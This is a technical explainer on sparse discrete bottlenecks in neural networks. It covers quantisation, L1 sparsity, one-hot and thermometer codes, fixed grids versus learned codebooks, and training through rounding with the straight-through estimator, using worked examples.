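# Sparse discrete bottlenecks: making network features readable by quantising them and penalising their L1 norm

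## What is a sparse discrete bottleneck, and why might it make a network readable?

A sparse discrete bottleneck is a layer inside a neural network whose outputs can take only a few fixed values and are mostly zero for any given input. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks compute, build such layers so that a person can read what passes from one part of the network to the next. The design combines two old techniques, rounding numbers to a grid and penalising their size so that most shrink to zero.

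### An ordinary hidden layer

A network that sorts photographs of birds into species can be split into two parts. The first part, the encoder $F$, turns a photograph $x$ into a list of a few hundred real numbers, and the later part $G$ turns that list into a species, so the whole network computes $G(F(x))$. Each coordinate of $F(x)$, as a function of the photograph, is a feature. If one feature stood for a red crown and another for a hooked beak, a zoologist could check the network's grounds for its answer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes a similar "ideal" image classifier, in which each neuron fires for only one visual property, such as the colour red or a dog snout.

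Real hidden layers seldom look like that. For one thing, the numbers are continuous. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, observe that no feature in such a vector is ever truly off; each is on to some degree, which greatly multiplies the possible interactions. (That is a little too strong for layers ending in a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to exactly zero, but it holds for most of the vectors inside a language model.)

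Many features are also polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input, so a reader learns little from knowing that one is active. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

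The usual hypothesis for why we observe polysemanticity is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon. Overlapping directions interfere, but concepts that rarely occur together rarely interfere, so the extra storage is worth the noise.

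### The parts of the bottleneck

A quantiser $q$ goes between the two halves of the network and rounds every feature to one of a few levels. In the simplest case, the uniform quantiser, the levels are equally spaced, and the distance between neighbours is the step. Ali, Zheltonozhskii and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Recovery of Semantic Attributes*, write the resulting network as $G \circ q \circ F$, and train it with a penalty on the rounded features. Leaving out terms particular to their method, the loss for one input $x$ with correct label $y$ is

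$$\ell\big(G(q(F(x))),\, y\big) + \lambda\, \lVert q(F(x)) \rVert_1 .$$

Here $\ell$ is the task loss, the L1 norm is the sum of the features' absolute values, and $\lambda$ sets how much task performance to trade for smaller features. Some designs replace the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps only the $k$ largest features. An optional function $b$, the binarisation, replaces each level with a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at that level's position and 0 elsewhere. Ali and colleagues use $b$ (with each one-hot vector's complement added) only to measure what the features mean; $G$ still receives the rounded numbers.

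For example, suppose $F(x) = (0.08,\ 1.93,\ -0.21,\ 0.34,\ 0.97,\ -0.05)$ and the levels are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Then $q(F(x)) = (0, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0)$. Two features are non-zero, so the L0 count is 2, and the L1 norm is 3. The function $b$ maps the second feature's value, 2, to $(0,0,1,0)$.

Sparsity is meant to leave fewer active features to inspect for each input, such as two for a photograph instead of six, and discreteness is meant to limit the values each feature can take. Six features with four levels each allow $4^6 = 4096$ different vectors, but only 154 if at most two features can be active. Even so, a layer of 512 on-or-off features has $2^{512}$ states, far too many to inspect one at a time. The bottleneck therefore helps only if each feature can be understood separately. In the six-feature layer, a reader would then need to interpret 18 cases (six features with three non-zero levels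 each) and could combine those interpretations to understand any vector.

Discreteness also makes it much safer to claim that two values of a feature mean the same thing. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with nearly all their weights at zero. They adopted a strict standard from earlier work for such claims, which is that swapping one value for the other should leave performance unchanged. Their continuous features met this standard on some tasks and failed it on others. With a quantiser, any two values that round to the same level meet it automatically, because $G$ receives the same number in both cases.

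*Probing the Latent World* (2026) argues that a discrete bottleneck is attractive because the sequence of symbols it emits is a complete record of what passed through it, and anyone can measure the sequence's statistics directly. The record shows what $F$ passed on but not how $F$ computed it, because $F$ and $G$ remain ordinary networks on either side of the bottleneck. The record is also complete only if no other path leads around the bottleneck.

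### Information in weak activations

Sparse features need not be discrete, and the most widely used ones are not. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that rebuilds another network's activations from a few active features out of many. Given an activation vector $a$, the version in Bricken and colleagues computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(a - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat a = W_d f + b_d ,$$

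where the $W$s are learned matrices and the $b$s learned offsets. Training minimises the squared error between $a$ and $\hat a$ plus an L1 penalty on $f$. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons, with hidden layers of 512 to 131,072 features, hoping to give each superposed concept a feature of its own. A transcoder, which *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes, has the same build but predicts a component's output from its input. The component is usually an MLP layer, the feed-forward block that alternates with attention in a language model.

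The features $f_i$ are still real numbers, and their meaning can change with their size. For example, one SAE feature in *Towards Monosemanticity* responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens (word pieces) on which the feature is active. That share is 25% when the feature is barely active, and it reaches 98% only above a strength of 5. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would conclude that the feature detects Arabic and miss the other text that activates it. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) describe a general concern that SAEs may "hide" uninterpretable information in the exact strength of each active feature.

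The worry goes back at least to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*. They changed a language model's activation function so that large values in a layer suppress small ones, so $(4,1,4,1)$ becomes roughly $(2,0,2,0)$. By itself, this reduced performance about as much as making the model 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm, which rescales the whole vector to a standard size, restored it. In blind tests, human judges could then suggest a meaning for about 60% of neurons, up from 35%, in models of up to 40 layers. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%.

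The problem was that the LayerNorm could enlarge activations the new function had just shrunk, and the authors came to suspect that superposition was being "smuggled through in smaller activations". One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. The sorting was informal and unblinded, so it is suggestive at most, but the authors later added a warning that strong activations are a poor guide to whether a neuron has one meaning.

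*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) gives more recent evidence for this. It compares ordinary neurons with transcoder features in a language model by testing how well examples of one feature can be told from examples of another. When tested on their strongest activations, the neurons did about as well as the transcoder features, but they did noticeably worse on examples drawn from the full range. If much of the polysemanticity is in weak activations, it is reasonable to try deleting them, as a quantiser with a level at zero does. The 0.34 in the small example above becomes 0, and no later rescaling can recover it.

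A feature's strength can carry meaning, however. Gao and colleagues found a feature in one of their models whose magnitude encodes how deeply a list is nested (outside any list, inside one, or inside a list within a list), and they had no trouble understanding it. Forcing this feature to be on or off would destroy a distinction that the model uses, while allowing three levels would keep it.

### Why on-or-off features can still be polysemantic

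Rounding removes the fine gradations within a feature, but what remains doesn't necessarily have a single meaning, and Bricken and colleagues give a reason to expect that it often won't. They trained language models in which only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and found that the neurons were still polysemantic.

Their explanation uses a model with one neuron that either fires or does not. The data contain four equally common, mutually exclusive concepts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability equally among three tokens, for an average cross-entropy loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and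 the loss is lower, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$.

With two such neurons, the loss can fall to zero while both stay polysemantic. One fires on A and B, the other on A and C, and neither on D, so the four on-off patterns identify the concept. Three neurons, one each for A, B and C, work equally well, with none firing on D. That code has 0.75 active neurons on average, against 1 for the two-neuron code, so an L1 penalty would favour it. This seems to be the best argument for combining quantisation with an L1 penalty, but it depends on the layer being wide enough to hold the readable code.

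Bricken and colleagues limit their conclusion to models trained on cross-entropy. Under squared error, which SAEs use, a code with one meaning per feature can achieve a loss as low as a polysemantic code, and sometimes lower.

### Three ways to use a bottleneck

The most direct use is to train a network with the bottleneck in place. Ali and colleagues did this for image classifiers, starting from weights trained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), to see whether attributes that nobody had labelled would appear among the features. Such a network can be read directly, without a second model to interpret it. The drawback is having to use a network trained to be readable, which may perform worse or need more computation than the alternative. Gao and colleagues put the computation for their sparse-weight models at 100 to 1000 times that of ordinary models of equal ability.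 Sparse weights are a different and harsher constraint than sparse features, so that figure doesn't apply to the bottleneck, but both methods can sacrifice performance or efficiency for readability.

One can also add the bottleneck to a trained network and then fine-tune the network so that its weights adapt to the restriction. Tamkin and colleagues did this with language models, replacing activations with sums of vectors from a learned list called the codebook. In preliminary experiments that kept the language model's own parameters fixed, performance was significantly worse.

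The third use leaves the original network unchanged and fits a separate discrete autoencoder to its activations, as Quirke and colleagues did with SAEs whose features are 0 or 1. Of the three uses, only this one describes a network as someone else trained it, but the description can be wrong. Quirke and colleagues found that binarising raised the reconstruction error, while *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025), which presents a different method, reports no significant difference from its baselines. Many of Quirke and colleagues' models also include a linear path from input to output that bypasses the binary features, and the information on that path is still continuous.

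Engineers also quantise networks to save memory, but their aim is to store weights and activations in fewer bits while changing the network's behaviour as little as possible, and nothing pushes features towards zero. A feature stored in 4 bits has 16 levels, every feature in the layer may be active at once, and a polysemantic neuron stays polysemantic. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that their codebooks transmit much less information than even 4-bit activations. Both fields use the straight-through estimator to train through the rounding step, which it ignores when computing gradients.

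### Testing whether features are readable

"Readable" needs a test, since people are good at finding themes in a handful of examples. If somebody has already labelled the data with attributes, one can ask how well each feature matches one of them. Plain accuracy is useless here, because a feature that never fires is 99% accurate for an attribute present in 1% of inputs. The common choice is the F1 score,

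$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + \mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}},$$

where TP, FP and FN count true positives, false positives and false negatives. Ali and colleagues pair each attribute with its best-matching feature, and each feature with its best-matching attribute, and combine the two averages. Their network never sees the attributes during training. The method can of course only credit a feature for a concept that is on somebody's list.

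Scored explanations don't need the list. In Quirke and colleagues' version, a language model receives 40 passages on which a feature is active, sampled across the full range of activation strengths, and writes a short description. A language model then uses the description to identify which of 100 new passages activate the feature, as half of them do. Its F1 score becomes the feature's score. In a stricter variant, it judges individual highlighted tokens. An unweighted average over features counts one that fires on half of all text the same as one that fires once in a million tokens, so the choice of weighting can change the result.

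Both tests measure correlation, and a feature may track a concept that the network doesn't use. Interventions address this by changing a feature's value and observing the output. When Bricken and colleagues set their Arabic feature to zero, the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse. Discrete features suit this test well because there are few values to try and $G$ has usually been trained on each of them. However, a feature that represented both Arabic script and DNA sequences would also pass, so a successful intervention doesn't by itself show that a feature has only one meaning.

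## What do uniform quantisation and one-hot coding do to the feature space?

If a uniform quantiser has $L$ levels, the lowest at $a$ and the highest at $b$, its step is $\Delta = (b-a)/(L-1)$. It rounds a feature $x$ to

$$q(x) = a + \Delta\,\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{clip}(x,a,b)-a}{\Delta}\right),$$

where clip moves any number outside the range to the nearer end of it. For example, five levels from 0 to 1 have a step of 0.25, so the levels are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the features $(0.07, 0.52, 0.93)$ become $(0, 0.5, 1)$. The output jumps halfway between levels, at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. It is flat everywhere else, so its derivative is almost always zero and training needs an approximate gradient.

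### Choosing the range

A layer's features often have no natural limits, so the designer has to choose $a$ and $b$. The quantiser that Ali and colleagues use sets them to the smallest and largest numbers in the array it is rounding. It divides the difference by $2^r-1$ to get the step for $r$ bits, and outputs whole numbers from 0 to $2^r-1$.

Uniform quantisation spaces its levels evenly across each array's range, so one extreme value makes the rounding coarser for everything else. With 4 bits (16 levels) and features between 0 and 3, the step is 0.2. A single feature of 30 raises the step to 2, and every feature below 1 then rounds to zero. The same number can also be assigned to different levels in different arrays, which makes it harder to learn what a level means.

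Negative numbers cause a separate problem, because this quantiser shifts all values up so that the smallest becomes 0. If the smallest value is −1 and the step is 1, a feature of −1 comes out as 0 and a feature of 0 comes out as 1. A penalty on the outputs would then pull features towards −1 instead of 0. Keeping the features non-negative avoids this.

Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Scalar Quantization*, fix the range in advance. They pass each feature $z$ through tanh, an S-shaped function whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, and then round:

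$$q(z) = \mathrm{round}\big(\lfloor L/2 \rfloor \tanh z\big).$$

For $L=5$ this gives the integers from −2 to 2, and an extreme feature no longer affects the others. The levels are equally spaced only after the squashing. In the original $z$, level 0 covers −0.26 to 0.26, level 1 covers 0.26 to 0.97, and level 2 covers everything above 0.97.

The formula works only for odd $L$, since for $L=4$ it would also produce five levels. For even $L$, Mentzer and colleagues shift and rescale the tanh, which gives the levels −2, −1, 0 and 1 when $L=4$. These levels are asymmetric but still include zero, which a sparse bottleneck needs.

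### The size of the rounding error

Rounding moves a number inside the range by at most half a step, so $|x-q(x)| \le \Delta/2$. In the example the limit is 0.125, and the three errors are 0.07, 0.02 and 0.07. If the error $e$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between $-\Delta/2$ and $\Delta/2$, its mean square is

$$\frac{1}{\Delta}\int_{-\Delta/2}^{\Delta/2} e^2\,de = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}.$$

For a step of 0.25, the mean squared error is about 0.005, which gives a typical error of 0.07. Halving the step cuts the mean squared error to a quarter.

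The formula assumes that no features fall outside the range and that the values within each cell (the interval that rounds to one level) are spread roughly evenly. Sparse features violate the second assumption. If a feature is exactly 0 for 90% of inputs and spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the rest, its mean squared error is a tenth of $\Delta^2/12$, because rounding doesn't change the zeros.

That low average can be misleading because all of the error falls on inputs where the feature is active. Rounding error is a fixed function of the feature, although engineers often model it as random noise. Here, rounding sets every activation below 0.125 to exactly 0.

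### A grid of cells

With $d$ features of $L$ levels each, the thresholds cut the feature space into $L^d$ boxes. The three features in the example give $5^3=125$ boxes. The vectors $(0.07, 0.52, 0.93)$ and $(0.12, 0.40, 1.00)$ lie in the same box, so the later network $G$ receives the same input, $(0, 0.5, 1)$, for both.

Two vectors in the same box may be only loosely similar. A full-sized box has sides of length $\Delta$, so two vectors in it can be almost $\Delta\sqrt d$ apart, which is 0.43 for three features and 5.7 for 512. Nearly identical vectors can also fall on opposite sides of a threshold and receive different levels.

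In a wide layer, almost every input has some feature that a tiny change could push across a rounding threshold. Suppose 512 features are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each has a 2% chance of lying within a hundredth of a step of a threshold, so the chance that none of them does is $0.98^{512}$, or about 3 in 100,000. Sparsity makes the rounded vector more stable, as well as shorter to read, because a feature at exactly 0 is half a step from the nearest threshold. If only five of the 512 features are active and the rest are 0, the chance that none is that close to a threshold rises to about 90%.

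A grid with many features may also merge few inputs. The largest layers in Ali and colleagues' work have 512 features of 4 bits each, which gives $2^{2048}$ boxes. The bird dataset they use has only 5,994 training photographs, so every photograph could have its own box. This is another reason to read the features one at a time.

Even for one feature, the threshold is simple only in feature space. A feature becomes 0.5 when it passes 0.375, but which photographs fall on either side of that threshold depends on the encoder $F$, which is a deep network. Mentzer and colleagues rely on this flexibility when they argue that a fixed grid can divide up images in about as complex a way as a learned codebook can, because the encoder and decoder can learn the complex mapping. This helps performance, but it also means that a fixed grid is no evidence that the features are simple functions of the input.

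### One-hot binarisation

The one-hot binarisation $b$ turns the three rounded features in the example into 15 entries:

$$(0,\ 0.5,\ 1)\ \mapsto\ (1,0,0,0,0\ \mid\ 0,0,1,0,0\ \mid\ 0,0,0,0,1).$$

One-hot coding loses no information, since the positions of the 1s give the levels, but it changes which vectors are close together. On the quantisation grid, 0 is four times as far from 1 as from 0.25. In one-hot form, any two different levels differ in exactly two entries, so they are $\sqrt2$ apart. Whole vectors that differ in $m$ features are $\sqrt{2m}$ apart, regardless of how much each feature differs.

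Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues (2025) note in *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* that one-hot coding suits distinct categories, such as kinds of fruit, but loses the order in continuous data. It also changes what an average means. The average of the grid values 0 and 0.5 is 0.25, which is the level between them, but the average of their one-hot vectors is $(0.5,0,0.5,0,0)$, which represents uncertainty between the two levels and gives no weight to the middle one.

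One-hot vectors also hide sparsity. The rounded vector $(0, 0.5, 1)$ has two non-zero features, but its one-hot form has three 1s, because an inactive feature has a 1 in the position for level 0. The L1 norm of the one-hot vector is always $d$, so an L1 penalty on it would have no effect. The penalty has to act on the rounded features, before $b$.

### What a linear readout gains

Suppose the later part of the network is a linear readout, which multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results. When it reads the rounded numbers, each feature has one weight, so its contribution must be a straight line. When it reads one-hot vectors, each level has its own weight and the score is

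$$\theta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} \theta_{j,k_j},$$

where $k_j$ is the level of feature $j$. The contribution of each feature can now be any step function. If one bird species has a moderately curved beak, and the second feature measures curvature, the weights $(0,0,1,0,0)$ give that species a point only when the feature is at 0.5. No straight line does this.

The model is still additive, so it cannot make a red crown count only when the beak is hooked. A $G$ with hidden layers can build step functions and interactions from the rounded numbers without one-hot coding, so one-hot coding matters most for simple readouts, which are also the easiest for people to check.

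Lenders have long used models of this form. *Feature quantization for parsimonious and interpretable predictive models* (Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues, 2019) describes the "scorecard", a table that gives a credit applicant points according to the interval each of their details falls in. Anyone can add up the points by hand. However, the inputs to a scorecard already have agreed meanings, unlike the features in a neural network.

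Only the differences between weights in a block have a definite meaning. The one-hot entries in each block sum to 1, so adding a constant to all the block's weights and subtracting it from $\theta_0$ leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, the weights $(0,0,1,0,0)$ with $\theta_0=0$ are equivalent to $(-1,-1,0,-1,-1)$ with $\theta_0=1$. A reader would conclude from the first set that a moderately curved beak counts in favour of the species, but from the second that every other beak counts against it. The three-feature example has 16 parameters including $\theta_0$, but its predictions depend on only 13 independent combinations of them.

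A convention removes the ambiguity. Ehrhardt and colleagues set the last weight in each block to zero, so each of the other weights is the difference between its level's contribution and the last level's. Alaya, Bussy and colleagues (2019), in *Binarsity*, instead require $\sum_k n_k\theta_k=0$, where $n_k$ is the number of training examples at level $k$. Each weight is then the difference between its level's contribution and the feature's average contribution.

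The extra weights also make overfitting easier, because the model no longer has any reason to treat neighbouring levels alike. Alaya and colleagues restore the order with a penalty on the differences between neighbouring weights, which in its simplest form is

$$\sum_{k=2}^{L} |\theta_k-\theta_{k-1}| .$$

Each non-zero difference is a threshold that the model uses, so the penalty favours a few large steps over many small ones. If the penalty makes all the weights in a block equal, the constraint on those weights forces them to be zero and the feature drops out of the model.

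### One-bit and thermometer codes

The simplest alternative is to compare the feature with one threshold and keep a single bit. In the running example, with a threshold of 0.125, the bit records whether the feature would have rounded to a nonzero value. This preserves whether the feature is active but discards its strength.

A thermometer code keeps the order of the levels by using several thresholds. Numbering the levels from $k=0$ to $k=L-1$, it has the bits

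$$t_m = 1 \text{ if } k>m,\ \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise},\qquad m=0,\dots,L-2.$$

The level 0.5 becomes 1100 and the level 1 becomes 1111, with the 1s filling in from the left as the level rises. *Learning from Hypervectors* (2023), a survey of ways to encode data as long vectors, points out that the overlap between two such codes reflects the distance between the original values.

Ordinary binary numbers are shorter than one-hot codes, but their individual bits are much harder to use. *Weightless Neural Networks for Efficient Edge Inference* (2022), a paper on networks built from lookup tables, observes that the top bit of an 8-bit number carries a lot of information while the lowest is essentially noise. Neighbouring values can also differ in every bit, as 3 (011) and 4 (100) do.

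The table compares the codes for one feature with five levels.

| Code | Entries | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Distance from 0 to 0.25 | Distance from 0 to 1 | Shape a linear readout can give |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded number | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | straight line |
| One bit (threshold 0.125) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | one step |
| One-hot | 5 | 10000 | 00100 | 00001 | $\sqrt2$ | $\sqrt2$ | any step function |
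| Thermometer | 4 | 0000 | 1100 | 1111 | 1 | 2 | any step function |

A linear readout can represent the same functions with one-hot and thermometer codes. A one-hot weight $\theta_k$ is the contribution of level $k$, while a thermometer weight is the change in contribution on crossing a threshold, $\theta_{k}-\theta_{k-1}$. An ordinary L1 penalty on thermometer weights is therefore the same as the simple penalty on differences above. The thermometer code also has no redundant weights. Its code for level $k$ contains $k$ ones, so an L1 penalty on the code itself would favour low levels, as does an L1 penalty on the rounded features when the lowest level is 0.

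The choice of code affects which statements about a feature are short. *CRISP* (2026), a method for building interpretable logical rules from binary inputs, tests thermometer codes partly because they need only one bit to express that a feature exceeds a level. One-hot coding needs two entries joined by "or" to express "above 0.5". It needs only one entry to express "exactly 0.5", which takes two bits in a thermometer code.

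One-hot coding also affects tests of readability. Ali and colleagues compare attributes with individual one-hot entries and their complements, which gives 16,384 candidates for 512 features of 4 bits. The complement of the level 0 entry is 1 whenever the feature is active, so an attribute that corresponds to "active at all" can score well. But no single entry or complement matches an attribute that corresponds to "above the middle level", even if the feature tracks it perfectly, so their score can underrate a graded feature.

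*CRISP* also tests unequally spaced thresholds, placed at quantiles of the training data so that each interval holds about the same number of examples. This works badly for sparse features. If a feature is zero for more than three quarters of inputs, all three quartile thresholds are zero and the code can record only whether the feature is active. Alaya and colleagues, who also use quantiles, merge any thresholds that coincide. Uniform levels can still distinguish several strengths of a sparse feature, although few examples may fall in the higher levels.

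### Does one-hot coding help a network learn?

Two experiments in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, seem to have conflicting results. Both involve world models, which are networks that predict how the agent's surroundings will change.

Meyer, White and Machado (2023), in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained an autoencoder to turn pictures of small mazes into entries from a learned codebook of 64 vectors. They then froze the autoencoder and trained world models on either the chosen codebook vectors or one-hot vectors marking which entries had been chosen. Both forms carried the same information, and they had the same shape because each codebook vector also had 64 numbers. Over 30 simulated steps, the world model using one-hot vectors reproduced the real distribution of maze states far more accurately. Since both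 forms were discrete, Meyer and colleagues conclude that the advantage probably came from the one-hot code being sparse and binary, though they did not test those two properties separately.

Scannell and colleagues trained an agent to control simulated robots, using a tanh grid whose codes each combine a five-level number with a three-level one. They then replaced the grid values with one-hot vectors in the networks that estimate rewards and choose actions. The agent needed about as much experience as before on every task except making a humanoid walk, but the much larger inputs slowed training. When the network that predicts the next state also used one-hot vectors, the agent failed to learn.

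The results can be reconciled because the tasks differed, as did the alternatives to one-hot coding. Order matters more for a robot, whose joint angles vary continuously, than for a maze with separate squares and a door that is open or shut. Unlike the numbers in a grid, those in a learned codebook vector need not follow any order. Meyer and colleagues compared one-hot vectors with codebook vectors, so they didn't show that one-hot vectors are better than rounded features.

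They also found that their discrete codes lost their advantage over continuous ones once the world model was large enough. A good code seems to spare a small network some computation that a large network can do. Neither experiment measured whether people could understand the codes.

### A fixed grid or a learned codebook?

Rounding each feature separately is called scalar quantisation. Vector quantisation instead replaces a whole vector with the nearest of $K$ vectors in a learned codebook. Each codebook vector's cell contains all the points closer to it than to any other codebook vector, so the cells need not be boxes, and training can put many small cells where the data are dense. The best-known example is the VQ-VAE, an autoencoder from 2017.

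Mentzer and colleagues proposed replacing the VQ-VAE's codebook with the tanh grid described above, a method they call finite scalar quantisation. It needs only a few features. Five features with 7, 5, 5, 5 and 5 levels have 4,375 combinations, close to the 4,096 entries of a comparable codebook.

The main reason for using a grid instead of a codebook was that codebooks are hard to train. As a codebook grows, many entries are never the nearest to any data point, so they go unused. Researchers have added extra loss terms to pull the entries and the data together, and have tried other remedies such as splitting popular entries to replace unused ones. A grid has no learned entries, so it doesn't need these fixes. The ordinary reconstruction loss already encourages the encoder to spread information over the available cells.

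In tests on ImageNet, the learned codebook used less than half its entries once it had more than about 2,000, while a 16,000-cell grid used almost all of its cells. On image generation and several other vision tasks, the grid scored 0.5–3% worse than the codebook. The codebook was slightly better at small sizes, which is consistent with its greater flexibility.

Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization*, argue that using every cell is the wrong goal. They compare methods by distortion, the mean squared distance between a vector and its quantised version, with the same number of available codes $K$. They include product quantisation, which splits the vector into blocks and gives each block its own codebook. Since any grid is also a possible codebook, the best achievable distortions must satisfy

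$$\mathcal E_{\text{vector}} \le \mathcal E_{\text{product}} \le \mathcal E_{\text{scalar}} .$$

The codebook's advantage depends on the data. For worst-case data filling a $d$-dimensional cube, Fang and colleagues prove that all three methods have distortion $d/K^{2/d}$, up to a constant factor. The codebook has a larger advantage when the features depend on one another. Suppose two features are always equal and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the data lie on the diagonal of a square. A grid of 25 cells has five levels per feature, and the diagonal passes through only five of the cells. A codebook can have all 25 entries on the diagonal, so its steps are a fifth as long and its squared error is about 25 times smaller.

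Fang and colleagues then tested this on ImageNet with 65,536 codes, replacing the quantiser in an existing image model. The best vector method had a distortion of 0.201, against 0.209 for the best product method and 0.231 for the best scalar one. Finite scalar quantisation used all its codes but had a distortion of 0.272. The original VQ-VAE method had a distortion of 0.422 and used only 0.2% of its entries. Across the methods, distortion predicted the quality of the reconstructed images almost perfectly, and much better than the share of codes in use did. Mentzer and colleagues were thus right that codebooks were hard to train at the time, but newer training methods have largely solved this problem.

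The comparison probably favours codebooks somewhat, because Fang and colleagues froze an encoder that was originally trained with a vector quantiser. An encoder trained with a grid can rearrange its features to suit the grid. In the diagonal example, it could merge the two equal features into one with 25 levels, which would remove the codebook's advantage. Freezing the encoder is the right way to isolate the quantiser's effect, but a bottleneck built for interpretability is usually trained together with its encoder.

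A grid is also easier to read than a codebook if each feature has its own meaning, an advantage that distortion doesn't measure. A reader has to interpret only 27 levels in the grid with 7, 5, 5, 5 and 5 levels, compared with 4,096 entries in a codebook of that size.

Mentzer and colleagues briefly examined what individual codes represented in their image models. They decoded some images from a single code repeated at every position, and others from the codes for the top half of one photograph joined to those for the bottom half of another. They found no evidence that individual codes represented fixed visual concepts, with either the grid or the codebook. The content of the image depended on the combination of codes and on the decoder.

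This was a small study, done by eye, of whole codes rather than the separate features that make them up. The models also had no sparsity penalty and were trained to pack as much of the image as possible into every code, close to the opposite of what a sparse bottleneck does. Still, the study is direct evidence that rounding alone, even to a few levels, doesn't give a code a meaning a person can name.

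## How can a network be trained through rounding?

Training adjusts the encoder's parameters by the chain rule. If a feature $x$ depends on a parameter $\theta$, and the later network $G$ receives $q(x)$, the loss $\ell$ changes with $\theta$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial q}\cdot\frac{dq}{dx}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}.$$

The middle factor is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it is undefined, so the whole product is zero for practically every input. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023), a survey, describes the gradient through a discrete encoder as either null or undefined. $G$ comes after the rounding and can still learn, but the features it receives never improve.

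### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator (STE) replaces the middle factor with 1. In the forward pass, the network still rounds the features, and $G$ computes the loss from the rounded values. In the backward pass, the training software computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each rounded feature and uses it as the derivative with respect to the unrounded feature, as if rounding were the identity function. The chain rule then continues through the encoder as usual.

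This takes one line of code. Let sg, short for stop-gradient, be an operation that returns its input but has a derivative of zero. The network computes

$$x + \mathrm{sg}\big(\mathrm{round}(x) - x\big).$$

For $x=0.4$ the value is $0.4+(0-0.4)=0$, so $G$ receives the rounded feature. The derivative is $1+0=1$, because sg sets the gradient of the second term to zero.

Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, named the straight-through estimator and credited the idea to an online lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, traced the idea to the perceptron of the 1950s, a single-layer network whose learning rule also treats a hard threshold as the identity.

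The backward pass can use the derivative of any differentiable surrogate for the discrete step, so the replacement need not be 1 (*Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator*, 2024). Two surrogates are especially common.

The clipped version passes the gradient only while the feature is inside the quantiser's range:

$$\frac{dq}{dx} \approx \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a<x<b,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

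Without clipping, a feature already far above the top level can keep growing even though its output cannot change. The drawback of clipping is that a feature below the range on every input receives no gradient and may stay at its lowest level permanently.

The sigmoid version is for on-or-off features. The network compares a number $a$ with a threshold of zero, and the backward pass multiplies the gradient by $\sigma(a)(1-\sigma(a))$, where $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$. This factor is 0.25 at the threshold and only 0.018 at $a=4$, so a feature that is firmly on or off changes slowly. Bengio and colleagues got better results without this factor.

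The tanh in Mentzer and colleagues' grid acts as a gentler form of clipping. If the STE skips only the rounding, the gradient still passes through the tanh, whose slope falls towards zero as $z$ becomes large in either direction. With five levels, the combined slope is 2 at $z=0$ and 0.02 at $z=3$.

### Two worked examples

Let a single trainable number $w$ produce the output $q=\mathrm{round}(w)$, and let the loss be $(q-1)^2$. Start at $w=0.4$ with a learning rate of 0.1. The output is 0, and the derivative of the loss with respect to $q$ is $2(0-1)=-2$. The STE uses $-2$ as the derivative with respect to $w$ as well, so the update is

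$$w \leftarrow 0.4 - 0.1\times(-2) = 0.6 .$$

The output changes to 1, the loss falls from 1 to 0, and training stops because the gradient is zero. With the true derivative, $w$ would have stayed at 0.4.

Now change the target to 0.3, which no level matches. The best output is 0, with a loss of 0.09, since an output of 1 has a loss of 0.49. When the output is 0, the STE gradient is $-0.6$ and $w$ rises by 0.06. When the output is 1, the gradient is $1.4$ and $w$ falls by 0.14. Starting from 0.41, $w$ takes the values

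$$0.41,\ 0.47,\ \mathbf{0.53},\ 0.39,\ 0.45,\ \mathbf{0.51},\ 0.37,\ 0.43,\ 0.49,\ \mathbf{0.55},\ 0.41,\ \dots$$

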